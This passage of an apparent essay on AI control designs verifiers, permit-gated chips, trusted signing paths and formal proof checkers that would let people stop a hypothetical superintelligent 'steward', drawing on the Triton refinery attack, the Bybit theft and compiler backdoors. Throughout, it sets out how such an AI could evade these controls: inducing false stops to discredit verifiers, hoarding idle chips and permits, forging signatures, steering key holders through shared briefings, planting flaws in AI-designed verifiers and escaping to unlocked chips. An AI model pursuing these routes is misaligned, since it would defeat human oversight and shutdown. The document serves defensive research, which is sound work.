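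The hackers installed malicious software, now known as Triton, that could replace the instructions in the safety controllers. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs what followed:

- **June 2:** The software accidentally shut down one safety controller and halted the refinery. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week.
- **June to August:** The hackers had two more months in the network and tested their programs several times.
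- **August 4, 7:43 p.m.:** Six safety controllers shut equipment down. The plant stayed closed for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

On the August evening, the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. In June, specialists from Schneider Electric had tested the faulty controller on site, taken it to their laboratory and found nothing very odd there either.

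### How a mismatch stopped the plant

A Triconex controller contains three processors that run the same program and vote on each result. If one gives a different result from the other two, the controller treats it as faulty and takes it out of service. The vote protects against random errors. If each processor had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at a given moment (an invented figure), at least two would be wrong about three times in a million.

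The controllers also compare the program across their processors. In August, this check failed because the programs on two processing units no longer matched. A controller in that state can't determine which version is right, so it brought the process to a safe stop, as designed. Dragos notes that an intrusion into a safety system doesn't have to make the plant unsafe, as long as the system fails into a safe state.

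The people at the plant were also lucky. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* quotes the security firm FireEye, which judged with moderate confidence that the attacker had shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. Sources told E&E News that the hackers had probably meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. If they had changed all the copies identically, the comparison would have found no mismatch. Three identical processors therefore give poor protection against an attacker who can write to all of them, although they protect well against a stray electrical fault.

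The people who found Triton were alerted only by the attackers' own bugs, and even then they missed the first warning. A steward would probably make fewer mistakes than these attackers did, so an unexplained false stop deserves a suspicious investigation, although the pressure to restart will be strong. A steward could also gain by causing false stops, because if a verifier kept halting it for no visible reason, people might lose faith in the verifier and disconnect it.

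The case supports a rule that nothing arriving over a network should be able to change a verifier while it is in service. A manual switch can enforce this if it physically blocks new instructions. People also have to know which position the switch is in. An independent alarm for a key left at "program" would cost very little and might have prevented the incident at Petro Rabigh.

Information may still need to leave the verifier. Dragos describes plants that let data flow out of the safety system through a read-only filter or a one-way link. Others keep the safety network completely separate. With either arrangement, engineers must go to the safety workstation in person to change the safety program, and a plant with a fully separate network can't use the safety sensors for its ordinary work. But safety programs should change much less often than ordinary ones, and a verifier that checks signatures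 and dates should hardly need to change at all.

A refinery's safety controller can act without an order. Engineers study the process in advance, decide which pressures and temperatures are dangerous, and set the controller to trip at those limits. Nobody knows how to define such limits for a steward. No gauge detects a mistaken medicine plan, and a superintelligence could do harm while every measurement people had thought to monitor stayed normal. A verifier for correction orders therefore depends on people to notice that something is wrong.

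### Three signatures on the wrong transaction

On February 21, 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in digital currency from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to the North Korean government.

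The money was in a cold wallet, a store of digital currency kept offline as far as possible. At least three signers had to approve each transaction (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*). This works like the two-person rule, except that a program counts the approvals. The number of key holders who must agree is called a quorum, and the next section covers how its size affects the two kinds of error.

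The thieves at Bybit changed what the signers saw. Stealing one signer's key would have gained them nothing. The exchange prepared and displayed its transactions using Safe{Wallet}, another company's product. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that an interim investigation traced the attack to the computer of one of that company's developers. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the developer had been tricked earlier in the month.

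When the signers opened the transaction on February 21, the screen showed false details. They approved the transaction they saw, but their keys signed a different one, which gave the thieves the money.

In the Bybit theft, almost all the usual security measures worked. The right people signed with their real keys, the signatures were valid, and nobody changed the message after they signed it. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* stresses that the thieves didn't exploit any flaw in the program that guarded the wallet. That program, the verifier in this case, correctly counted enough genuine approvals.

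A signature covers the data that reaches the signing key, but a person can read that data only after software turns it into words and numbers on a screen. If the software displays the data falsely, the signer approves something they never read. The Bybit case shows that an independent verifier's protection against false information has to extend to the screens of the people who give the orders.

More signers wouldn't have helped if they had used the same compromised display. The three signers had separate keys, but they all relied on one supplier for their information about the transaction. Three ministers with separate keys would likewise give little protection against a steward that ran all their screens.

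### A trusted path

The signers needed what computer security specialists call a trusted path, a channel between a person and the verifier that other software can't imitate or alter. It must guarantee that the words the person sees on the screen come from the verifier and that the button press the verifier receives comes from the person.

For example, some Windows computers require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in. A malicious program could collect passwords by displaying a perfect copy of the login screen, but the operating system doesn't pass that key combination to ordinary programs, so pressing it brings up the real screen. The user doesn't have to spot the fake, because he starts the exchange himself with an action that a fake can't intercept. This protects him only while the operating system can be trusted, so it wouldn't help on a computer that the steward ran.

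For correction orders, a trusted path might use a small device that has its own screen and buttons and does nothing else. A minister could stop a steward like this:

1. The minister takes the device out of a safe and chooses an order from a short list. He never uses it because a message on another screen asks him to.
2. The device shows the whole order in plain words, for example "Stop all sites. Valid until 18:00 today."
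3. He presses a button, and the device signs exactly the text that it has just shown him.
4. The order travels to the verifier, which checks it and returns a signed receipt.
5. The device checks the receipt and displays it.

The order could even travel over a network that the steward controls, because the signatures would expose an altered order or a forged receipt. The steward could block either message, but then the minister would get no receipt and would know to try another route, such as sending somebody to the building. Somebody still has to check that the machines are off, even if a receipt arrives.

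The attack on Bybit came through a supplier, so it would be unwise to buy every minister's device from a single supplier. Several makers could build the devices independently, and inspectors could take samples apart. A device that displays and signs a few fixed orders can be simple enough for inspectors to understand completely. The steward should have no part in designing, shipping or repairing the devices.

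The Bybit theft suggests that an order should be short enough for its signer to read in full on a screen that the steward can't touch. Stop orders can easily meet this standard, but orders to change the AI can't, because a modern AI consists of billions of numbers and a device could display only a short fingerprint of the new version. The minister would have to trust whoever told him which version the fingerprint belonged to and how that version would behave. A trusted path would prove which fingerprint he had approved, but he still wouldn't know whether approving it was wise.

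The comparison with Bybit fails because the exchange soon knew it had been robbed. The money was gone, and The Block could report a probable source of the attack five days later. A steward that tricked officials into extending its powers wouldn't have to take anything they would miss. The trusted path would show them the exact text they were signing, but their reasons for signing it would still come from screens the steward ran. To discover the deception, they would need facts from outside those screens, such as a count of deaths that hospital staff keep on paper.

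## Chips that stop unless a signed permit arrives

Engineers could make a steward's computers halt unless they keep receiving permits, which are signed authorizations that expire. People could then stop the steward by no longer signing permits, so it would have no stop order to block. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call this the only reliable way to build a remote off switch, because a chip's owner controls what reaches the chip and can block any signal to stop.

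The check would sit inside each specialized AI chip that a steward runs on, much as coded locks sit deep inside nuclear weapons.

The idea grew out of export controls. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation described offline licensing, in which a chip needs an up-to-date permit but no internet connection. As Ansari recounts in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a chip whose permit ran out would fall to 1% of its normal performance, making a smuggled chip almost worthless. But a steward with a million chips would still have the computing power of ten thousand running at full speed, so its chips would have to halt completely.

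### From request to halt

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip needs, such as routing data left or right, and it does this job only while it has permission. Renewal works like this:

1. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to the people who issue permits.
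2. If they approve, they sign a permit that is valid only for that number and send it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the factory wired permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature passes, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.
5. Every operation that the block lets through uses up one unit of the allowance.
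6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations fail.

The random number prevents replay attacks. It is 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion permits, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about one in 10²⁵.

Each block both verifies the permit and carries out the shutdown, so there is no wire between the two steps to cut. To use a chip without permits, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

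A circuit of 40,000 transistors is probably small enough for people to analyse completely, as Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor demands. His second requirement, that nothing can skip the check, is harder to meet. Petrie warns that an attacker might rearrange a program to use only pathways that no block controls. To rule this out, auditors would have to trace every route through the chip.

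### Counting work instead of time

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier proposed putting the check in firmware, the built-in software a chip loads when it starts. His sample permit lets one specified chip run for 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

Both of Petrie's designs count work, so an attacker can't extend a permit by setting a clock back. However, an idle chip doesn't use up its allowance, so a steward could leave some chips switched on but idle and save them for when people stopped signing permits. With the firmware design, it could also stockpile unused permits. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old permits before they issue more. A permit could also carry an expiry date, but then the chip would need a clock that the steward couldn't alter.

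Petrie and his colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design that seals each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

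The guarantee processor is programmable, so it can enforce more detailed rules than on and off. For example, it could let small jobs run freely but require a permit for a very large one, or refuse to work unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months. But a programmable processor is harder to analyse than a fixed circuit, and anyone who can sign an update can change the verifier. The hackers at Petro Rabigh got into the safety controllers in a similar way, using switches that allowed new instructions to be loaded.

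### The steward has to obtain a yes

If a steward runs on chips that need permits, cutting a wire or wrecking the verifier would shut it down. To keep running, it has to forge a permit, steal the signing keys, manipulate the people who sign, find a way around the blocks, or move to other chips.

The signature scheme matters much more when a chip needs a permit to keep running than when it runs until it receives a stop order. A steward that breaks the scheme can forge permits and authorize itself indefinitely, whereas under the stop-order design it could only forge orders to stop itself.

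Requiring permits also lets outsiders cause a false stop by blocking them. In the worst case, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips for good. Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places and making permits last for days, to allow time to restore a broken link or deliver permits by satellite or on a storage device.

But a permit that lasts a week may let a steward run for up to a week after people have decided to stop it, which is far too long in an emergency. Staff would also need a power breaker they could throw by hand. Permits would be most useful if the steward had already disabled the breaker or was running somewhere nobody could reach.

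The chip checks only the permit's signature. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which proposes a similar licence for AI agents, relies on people outside the device to judge whether an AI has done harm, because hardware can't. It concludes that whoever holds the signing key has the authority to govern.

### Five key holders

Splitting that authority among several people makes it harder to steal. Suppose five people each hold a key, and any three can renew the steward's permit. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, and their absences are independent, the chance that at least three are missing is:

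10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

So each renewal has about a 0.12% chance of ending in a false stop. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has captured any given key holder, by bribery, threats or deception. If the captures are independent, the chance that at least three holders would sign an illegitimate renewal is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

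That is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key holder. But if all five learn about the steward from the same AI-written briefing, and it has a 10% chance of misleading everyone who reads it, the chance of an illegitimate renewal returns to about 10%, and a larger quorum doesn't reduce it.

| Signatures needed, out of five | False stop, per renewal | Illegitimate renewal, independent holders | Illegitimate renewal, shared briefing |
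|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% | 10% |

Shorter permits raise the risk of a false stop because each renewal is another chance to fail. With daily renewals and a quorum of three, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is about 34%. With weekly renewals it is about 6%. Key holders could reduce the risk by renewing each permit several days before it expires, which leaves time to try again if the first attempt fails. This helps less in a war or a storm, when the same people may be out of reach for days.

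The quorum also determines how many of the five signers must refuse in order to stop the steward. Three must refuse if the permit needs three signatures, but only two if it needs four. A steward that wanted to keep running would therefore prefer a small quorum, and it might be able to cite a recent false stop as a reason for one.

The five could use separate sources so that they don't all depend on the same briefing. One might talk to hospital staff, and another might send inspectors to the power stations. Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to sign before a large AI training run can start, and lists what to do about an unresponsive signer as an open question.

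### Smugglers, states and stewards

Most of these designs were aimed at people who shouldn't have the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier proposals for this focus and treats the AI itself as a possible insider threat. Its design would let a chip slow an AI down by degrees.

| Design | Adversary its designers had in mind |
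|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Smugglers, thieves and other owners without approval |
| Embedded off-switches | A secret non-state project with about $1 billion or, more ambitiously, a state that openly tries to unlock its chips |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Determined states |
| Throttling circuits | An AI with broad access to the computer's software, a malicious person, or both |

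The survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats well-resourced states as the main threat. Fear of losing control of a superintelligence does motivate some of this work. It is the main reason Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. However, they would use these means to restrain companies and states before anyone built a superintelligence.

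A steward would be a different kind of opponent from a smuggler. A smuggler has the chip on a workbench and can attack it with lasers and probes, but he can't influence the design of the next generation of chips or write the regulator's briefings. A steward might be able to do both. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, so a few unlocked chips would be tolerable, but a steward might need only a few to preserve a copy of itself.

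### What engineers have built and tested

Some of the technology is already on the market. The H100 checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and won't load older versions. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which Ansari cites as a commercial practice similar to offline licensing. In 2024, Petrie guessed that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a more robust version six.

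The complete system was much further off when Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. He rated off-switches inside chips as plausible but still in need of research, with no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The survey of verification mechanisms gives a shorter timeline for one version of the guarantee processor, estimating that engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

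Ma and colleagues tested their throttling circuits in a detailed simulation of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. When they cut one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level, performance fell by up to 80%. The chip settled at the slower speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second. These results show that the method can slow an AI, but the researchers didn't test whether an AI could defeat it, because they assumed that neither an AI nor a person could alter the circuits.

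### Cheap attacks on secure hardware

Other secure hardware has a poor record against people who have physical access to it. Many server processors offer confidential computing, which is meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. They can also produce an attestation, a signed report of what the machine is running.

In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham broke these protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost less than 50 euros. They needed only brief physical access, such as maintenance staff have. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a later attack on newer machines. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They could forge attestations from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They also ran AI workloads with no protection while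 passing Nvidia's attestation check.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because its product was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position.

None of these attacks targeted a chip that needs permits. Petrie's main design would also give an attacker less to steal, because its blocks store only a public key. The attacks are more of a problem for regulators who rely on attestations to learn whether chips have used their permits, and for early guarantee processors, which might reuse today's confidential computing. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would leave enough room for defences against physical attack.

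He argues that the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, as long as a break-in leaves evidence for inspectors to find, which is roughly how nuclear inspections work. But KU Leuven says its attack can leave no trace. Evidence also deters only an adversary who fears getting caught, such as a state that may face sanctions for breaking its chips. A steward that has escaped control before the inspectors arrive has little to fear from them.

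A steward can't physically reach the chips itself, but it might direct robots, schedule the maintenance crews or pay somebody to do so. The people who guard the chips should therefore not get their instructions, rosters or pay from it.

### HAWK and the choice of a signature scheme

A steward that could forge signatures might not need to tamper with the chips. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude worked with one researcher, who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, and needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing.

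The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Its designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the key size, but this would have removed much of HAWK's advantage over its rivals. They withdrew HAWK the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

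The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) calls it especially worrying that the attack needed no new kind of mathematics. Claude had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. The post predicts more results like this for public-key schemes, which depend on a small number of neatly structured mathematical problems that few people have studied closely. It expresses more confidence in symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one secret key, because their designers deliberately make them messy and hard to untangle.

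If a chip's public key and checking method are wired in and somebody breaks the signature scheme, the owner has to replace the chip. A chip with updatable firmware can switch to another scheme, but it may have to rely on the broken one to verify the update. Designers who expect a chip to serve for years should therefore prefer old, heavily studied schemes with keys much longer than seem necessary. They might also consider signatures built only from hash functions, which NIST standardized in 2024 and which don't need the mathematical structure that makes other public-key schemes vulnerable.

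Petrie would also mix cryptographic schemes on the same chip. Some blocks would use a standard public-key method, some would use methods designed to resist quantum computers, and some would share a secret key with the issuer. An attacker who broke one scheme would unlock only the blocks that used it, and the others would still halt the chip.

He also sketches a block that uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret random bits, and each permit must include 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After about 100 permits over five years, an eavesdropper could know half of the bits. To forge the next permit, the eavesdropper would still have to guess about 25 bits, which takes up to 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one attempt per second. This is weak by the standards of cryptography, but no mathematical discovery could make it weaker. Its weak point is the issuer's list of the bits,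 which a steward could try to steal.

The public learned about HAWK's weakness because Anthropic published it. A steward that found a flaw in the permit scheme would have a strong reason to keep quiet, and its forged permits would look exactly like real ones. The issuers could detect them only by comparing the permits they had signed with the work the chips had done, for example by measuring a building's power draw.

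### Chips that an AI helped to design

Petrie and his colleagues sketch a future in which software-engineering AIs write the systems that check how people use the chips, and other AIs use at least as much computing power to look for mistakes. This would speed up a slow project, but it would also give an AI the chance to plant a flaw in the verifier that will later control it or its successors.

Ansari's analysis of hostile states suggests that even a state with an excellent laboratory couldn't plausibly edit thousands of chips one by one, but that a backdoor added in the design or at the factory would spread to every chip in a production run. Inspectors could look for a backdoor by taking apart a random sample of chips. If somebody had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But if the backdoor was in the approved design, every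 chip would match its blueprint, so the inspectors would find nothing wrong.

The best protection may be for people to finish designing the security block's circuit and supporting firmware while AIs are still too weak to hide a flaw from human reviewers. A formal proof that the firmware meets its specification would add to their confidence. But HAWK suggests that AIs can already see things in a design that years of human review have missed, so the time to do this may be short or already past.

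### Copies on unlocked chips

A steward could also keep running after every locked chip halts if a copy of it is on an older chip without permit circuits. Such chips will remain in use for years, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing power will stay outside any permit system during the transition.

Governments could reduce this risk by tracing existing stockpiles of older chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges them to do so, and also to keep AI chips in a small number of large data centres and to require new chips to prove their location before they will work. Petrie and his colleagues also propose encrypting an AI so that only approved chips could run it. A stolen copy would then be useless on an unlocked chip, unless someone had extracted the decryption key.

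These precautions have to be in place before the steward starts work, because it needs to escape only once. It may also need fewer chips as AI becomes more efficient. Permits would still help if some copies escaped, since a steward on a few thousand old chips would probably be slower and weaker than one with millions. However, the escaped copies would be opponents that people could no longer stop by withholding signatures.

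### Halting something that people depend on

If a lapsed permit could black out hospitals, officials would have a strong reason to sign whatever they are shown. Renewal would then become automatic, even though the chips are designed to stop by default. A steward could encourage this habit by making itself harder to do without.

Petrie and his colleagues describe baseline rules that would soften the halt by letting a chip with an expired permit still run small jobs or programs that the authorities had approved as safe. Hospital records could then stay available while the steward was off. But the researchers warn that it would be hard to force owners to fix a loophole in these rules later. If the steward had written the hospital software, it might also have hidden something in it.

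Chips could also slow down in stages as a permit ran out, using circuits like those of Ma and colleagues. Hospitals would get a warning before the system stopped, and key holders would get another chance to correct an accidental lapse. The slowed AI could still be dangerous, since even at a fifth of its usual speed it may think much faster than the committee deciding what to do about it.

If different regions' permits expired on different days, a single missed renewal wouldn't stop everything at once. Officials could also let one region's permit lapse on purpose each month, after arranging for staff and backup systems to take over. This would test whether the chips halt regardless of the steward's choice, unlike a drill in which it decides whether to obey. It would also show whether the hospitals could manage without the steward.

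## Simple checkers and other AIs as verifiers

The permit check on a chip can be small enough for people to read in full. But they read a design or source code, which other software turns into the circuit or program that runs. A steward that has influenced this software could corrupt a verifier even if its source code is perfect.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into the instructions that a processor executes. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a change in one in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", his 1984 Turing Award lecture:

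1. Alter the compiler's source code so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens any account.
2. Add a second alteration, so that whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both alterations into the new one.
3. Translate this source code once and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. If they rebuild the compiler from its clean source code, they have to use the existing compiler, which puts both alterations back. Thompson warned that the same trick works on other software that handles programs, and even on a processor's built-in microcode, where it is harder to find.

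A steward could target the signature check in a verifier instead of a login program. The finished verifier might then accept a second public key that appears nowhere in its source code. The steward would need access only to a compiler that the engineers later used to build the verifier.

### Compiling twice

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler from a different maker. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T. In the simplest case, where A's makers built it from its own source code, the test works like this:

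1. Use A to translate its own source code, and confirm that this reproduces A exactly.
2. Use T to translate A's source code. The result is a new compiler that should do the same job as A, although its file will look different because T translates in its own way.
3. Use the new compiler to translate A's source code again.
4. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A is unaltered, the files match, because A and the new compiler follow the same source code and so produce the same translation. If A contains Thompson's alterations, the files differ, because T never inserted those alterations into the file made in step 3. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that somebody had deliberately corrupted, and it detected the corrupted one.

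The test depends on several assumptions:

- T has no hidden alteration that affects how it translates A's source code. It may be slow or have other faults.
- A gives exactly the same output every time it translates the same source code.
- The computer that runs the test doesn't falsify the files or the comparison.
- Somebody has read the source code and found it clean. The test shows only that the program matches its source code, so a backdoor written openly in the source code would pass.

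A steward that maintained most of the world's software could break the first and third assumptions at once. Engineers could guard against this by keeping a compiler and a computer made before any AI could have tampered with them. The compiler doesn't need to be good, so they might be able to use one from a museum.

seL4 is a small operating system kernel built for security. According to its website, an automatic tool proves that the finished program matches its source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. People still have to trust the tool that checks the proof.

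### A small checker for a large prover

Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 in a minute with pencil and paper. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes much longer, but checking someone else's answer still takes only a minute. Mathematical proofs can also be easier to check than to find. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program can test each step regardless of how anyone thought of it or how persuasively it is presented.

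On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Nobody could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

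They used four criteria from Xena's blog post about AI-written proofs, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement has to express the intended theorem, the code has to compile, the code has to prove that statement, and the proof has to be valid. Experts had already vetted the statement, which takes only a few lines in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the checker nanoda took just under 28 minutes and con-leche took three and a quarter minutes.

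The checkers read an export of the proof, a data file listing its steps, and never ran Alpöge's code, so malicious code in the proof couldn't have reached them. A verifier should likewise treat everything from a steward as data and never run it.

Sutherland's log also records results that were neither a pass nor a fail. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it contained a construction that version didn't support. Another checker reached its step limit on five files, then passed them once he raised the limit. The designers of a verifier have to decide in advance what should happen after such a result, because a machine that runs until told to stop will keep running if the check on the stop order never finishes.

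### Two bugs at once

In July 2026, someone published a false formal disproof, produced with an AI's help, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's official checker, the kernel, and a week-old version of another checker, nanoda. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that it passed because of two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The person who published it thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

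Two checkers, like the matching processors at Petro Rabigh, protect better against random errors than against an opponent, who can search for a false proof that passes both. A superintelligence would be very good at this. De Moura still thinks a second checker is worthwhile, since the false proof needed two bugs instead of one. An AI that later searched the official kernel for errors found several more, and nanoda caught every one.

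He also rejected a proposal to restrict the tools people use to write proofs, saying, "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term". A verifier for a steward likewise has to reject a forged permit even if the steward has promised never to make one.

The more thorough remedy is a checker that has been proved never to accept a false theorem. Con-leche is one, and its guarantee assumes only that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler that built con-leche could still contain an error, so its developers also made a version in another language, Rust. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both compilers, which is Wheeler's reasoning applied to accidental errors.

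Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude had also helped find the Riemann proof, and two outside mathematicians both used Claude Code to run their checks (Sutherland and Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The theorem doesn't depend on this overlap, because people wrote some of the other checkers and dozens of people compiled the code. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a Lean bug unprompted. But the steward's own family of AIs shouldn't write both the proof and the checker and also run the check on the person's behalf.

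Checking can also take more computing power than the checker has. Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. The loan was reasonable between a company and a mathematician, but a regulator who had to borrow the steward's computer to check its proof would again be relying on the steward to check itself.

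### Proving the verifier's code

A proof checker can check a proof that the verifier's program follows its specification, such as "Open the breaker if, and only if, the order has a valid signature under this key and a higher number than any earlier order." Unlike a test, such a proof covers every possible order, not just those somebody tried. The checker can't tell whether a minister sent the order, because that isn't a mathematical question.

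Formal verification used to take too long for most software. Verifying seL4, which has roughly 10,000 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs.

The two projects proved different things, so dividing 20 person-years by the time Claude took doesn't give a meaningful speed-up. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes and nothing more. The new proofs show that programs built from the libraries don't crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the new proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind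 of processor and operating system. A verifier could run without crashing and still accept every forged order.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer precedent for a verifier. AI agents proved that the unmodified code of Signal, the secure messaging system, authenticates the people in a conversation and keeps past messages secret if a key later leaks, among other properties. They proved this for the machine code, so the proof holds even if the compiler was corrupt. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People have to get those 26,000 lines right, since an error there could make the proof worthless. That is a lot to read carefully, but a verifier that only checked signatures and dates should need fewer lines.

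Together these results suggest that engineers could now prove a verifier's program correct, probably in much less time than it took for seL4. They would need to write the specification themselves and give the steward no access to it.

### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro would extend this method to everything a powerful AI touches. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that people should run a powerful AI only with a proof that it meets requirements people have set. They propose three main layers:

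- Programs would come with proofs of their own good behaviour, and a computer would check the proof before running the program.
- Hardware would run only programs with valid proofs, and would have its own proof of resistance to tampering.
- Contracts built on this hardware would control what an AI could do in the world, such as which machines it could operate.

An AI might write both the programs and the proofs. People wouldn't have to understand or trust the AI, because even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. If an AI's learned behaviour is too tangled to prove anything about, Tegmark and Omohundro propose having other AIs extract what it has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

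This argument is right about the mathematics. The main objection is that a proof covers a specification, which may fail to describe the physical world or what people meant. *The Proof*, by the seL4 team at Trustworthy Systems, warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Xena gives a two-line example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A safety requirement that is too weak would not be exposed this way, because it is easier to prove than the right one. For example, engineers might prove that a valid order always cuts the power to a steward's data centre, but the proof would still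 hold if the steward had copied itself to another building and kept running there.

AI help with writing specifications may make this worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from ordinary language into formal language usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on one could give false assurance. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that the limits of a proof are the conditions that make it meaningful, as long as people can inspect them. People could inspect a page of assumptions about a breaker, but the assumptions behind a proof that a steward will never harm anyone would have to describe hospitals, governments and human psychology, and nobody knows how to write them.

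The physical world also changes after the proof is finished. A relay can weld shut, or a maintenance crew can connect a second cable. And "the minister signed freely" has no formal definition, so it can't be stated in a theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan therefore looks much more practical for a verifier than for the steward it checks.

### When checking a hacked agent is possible

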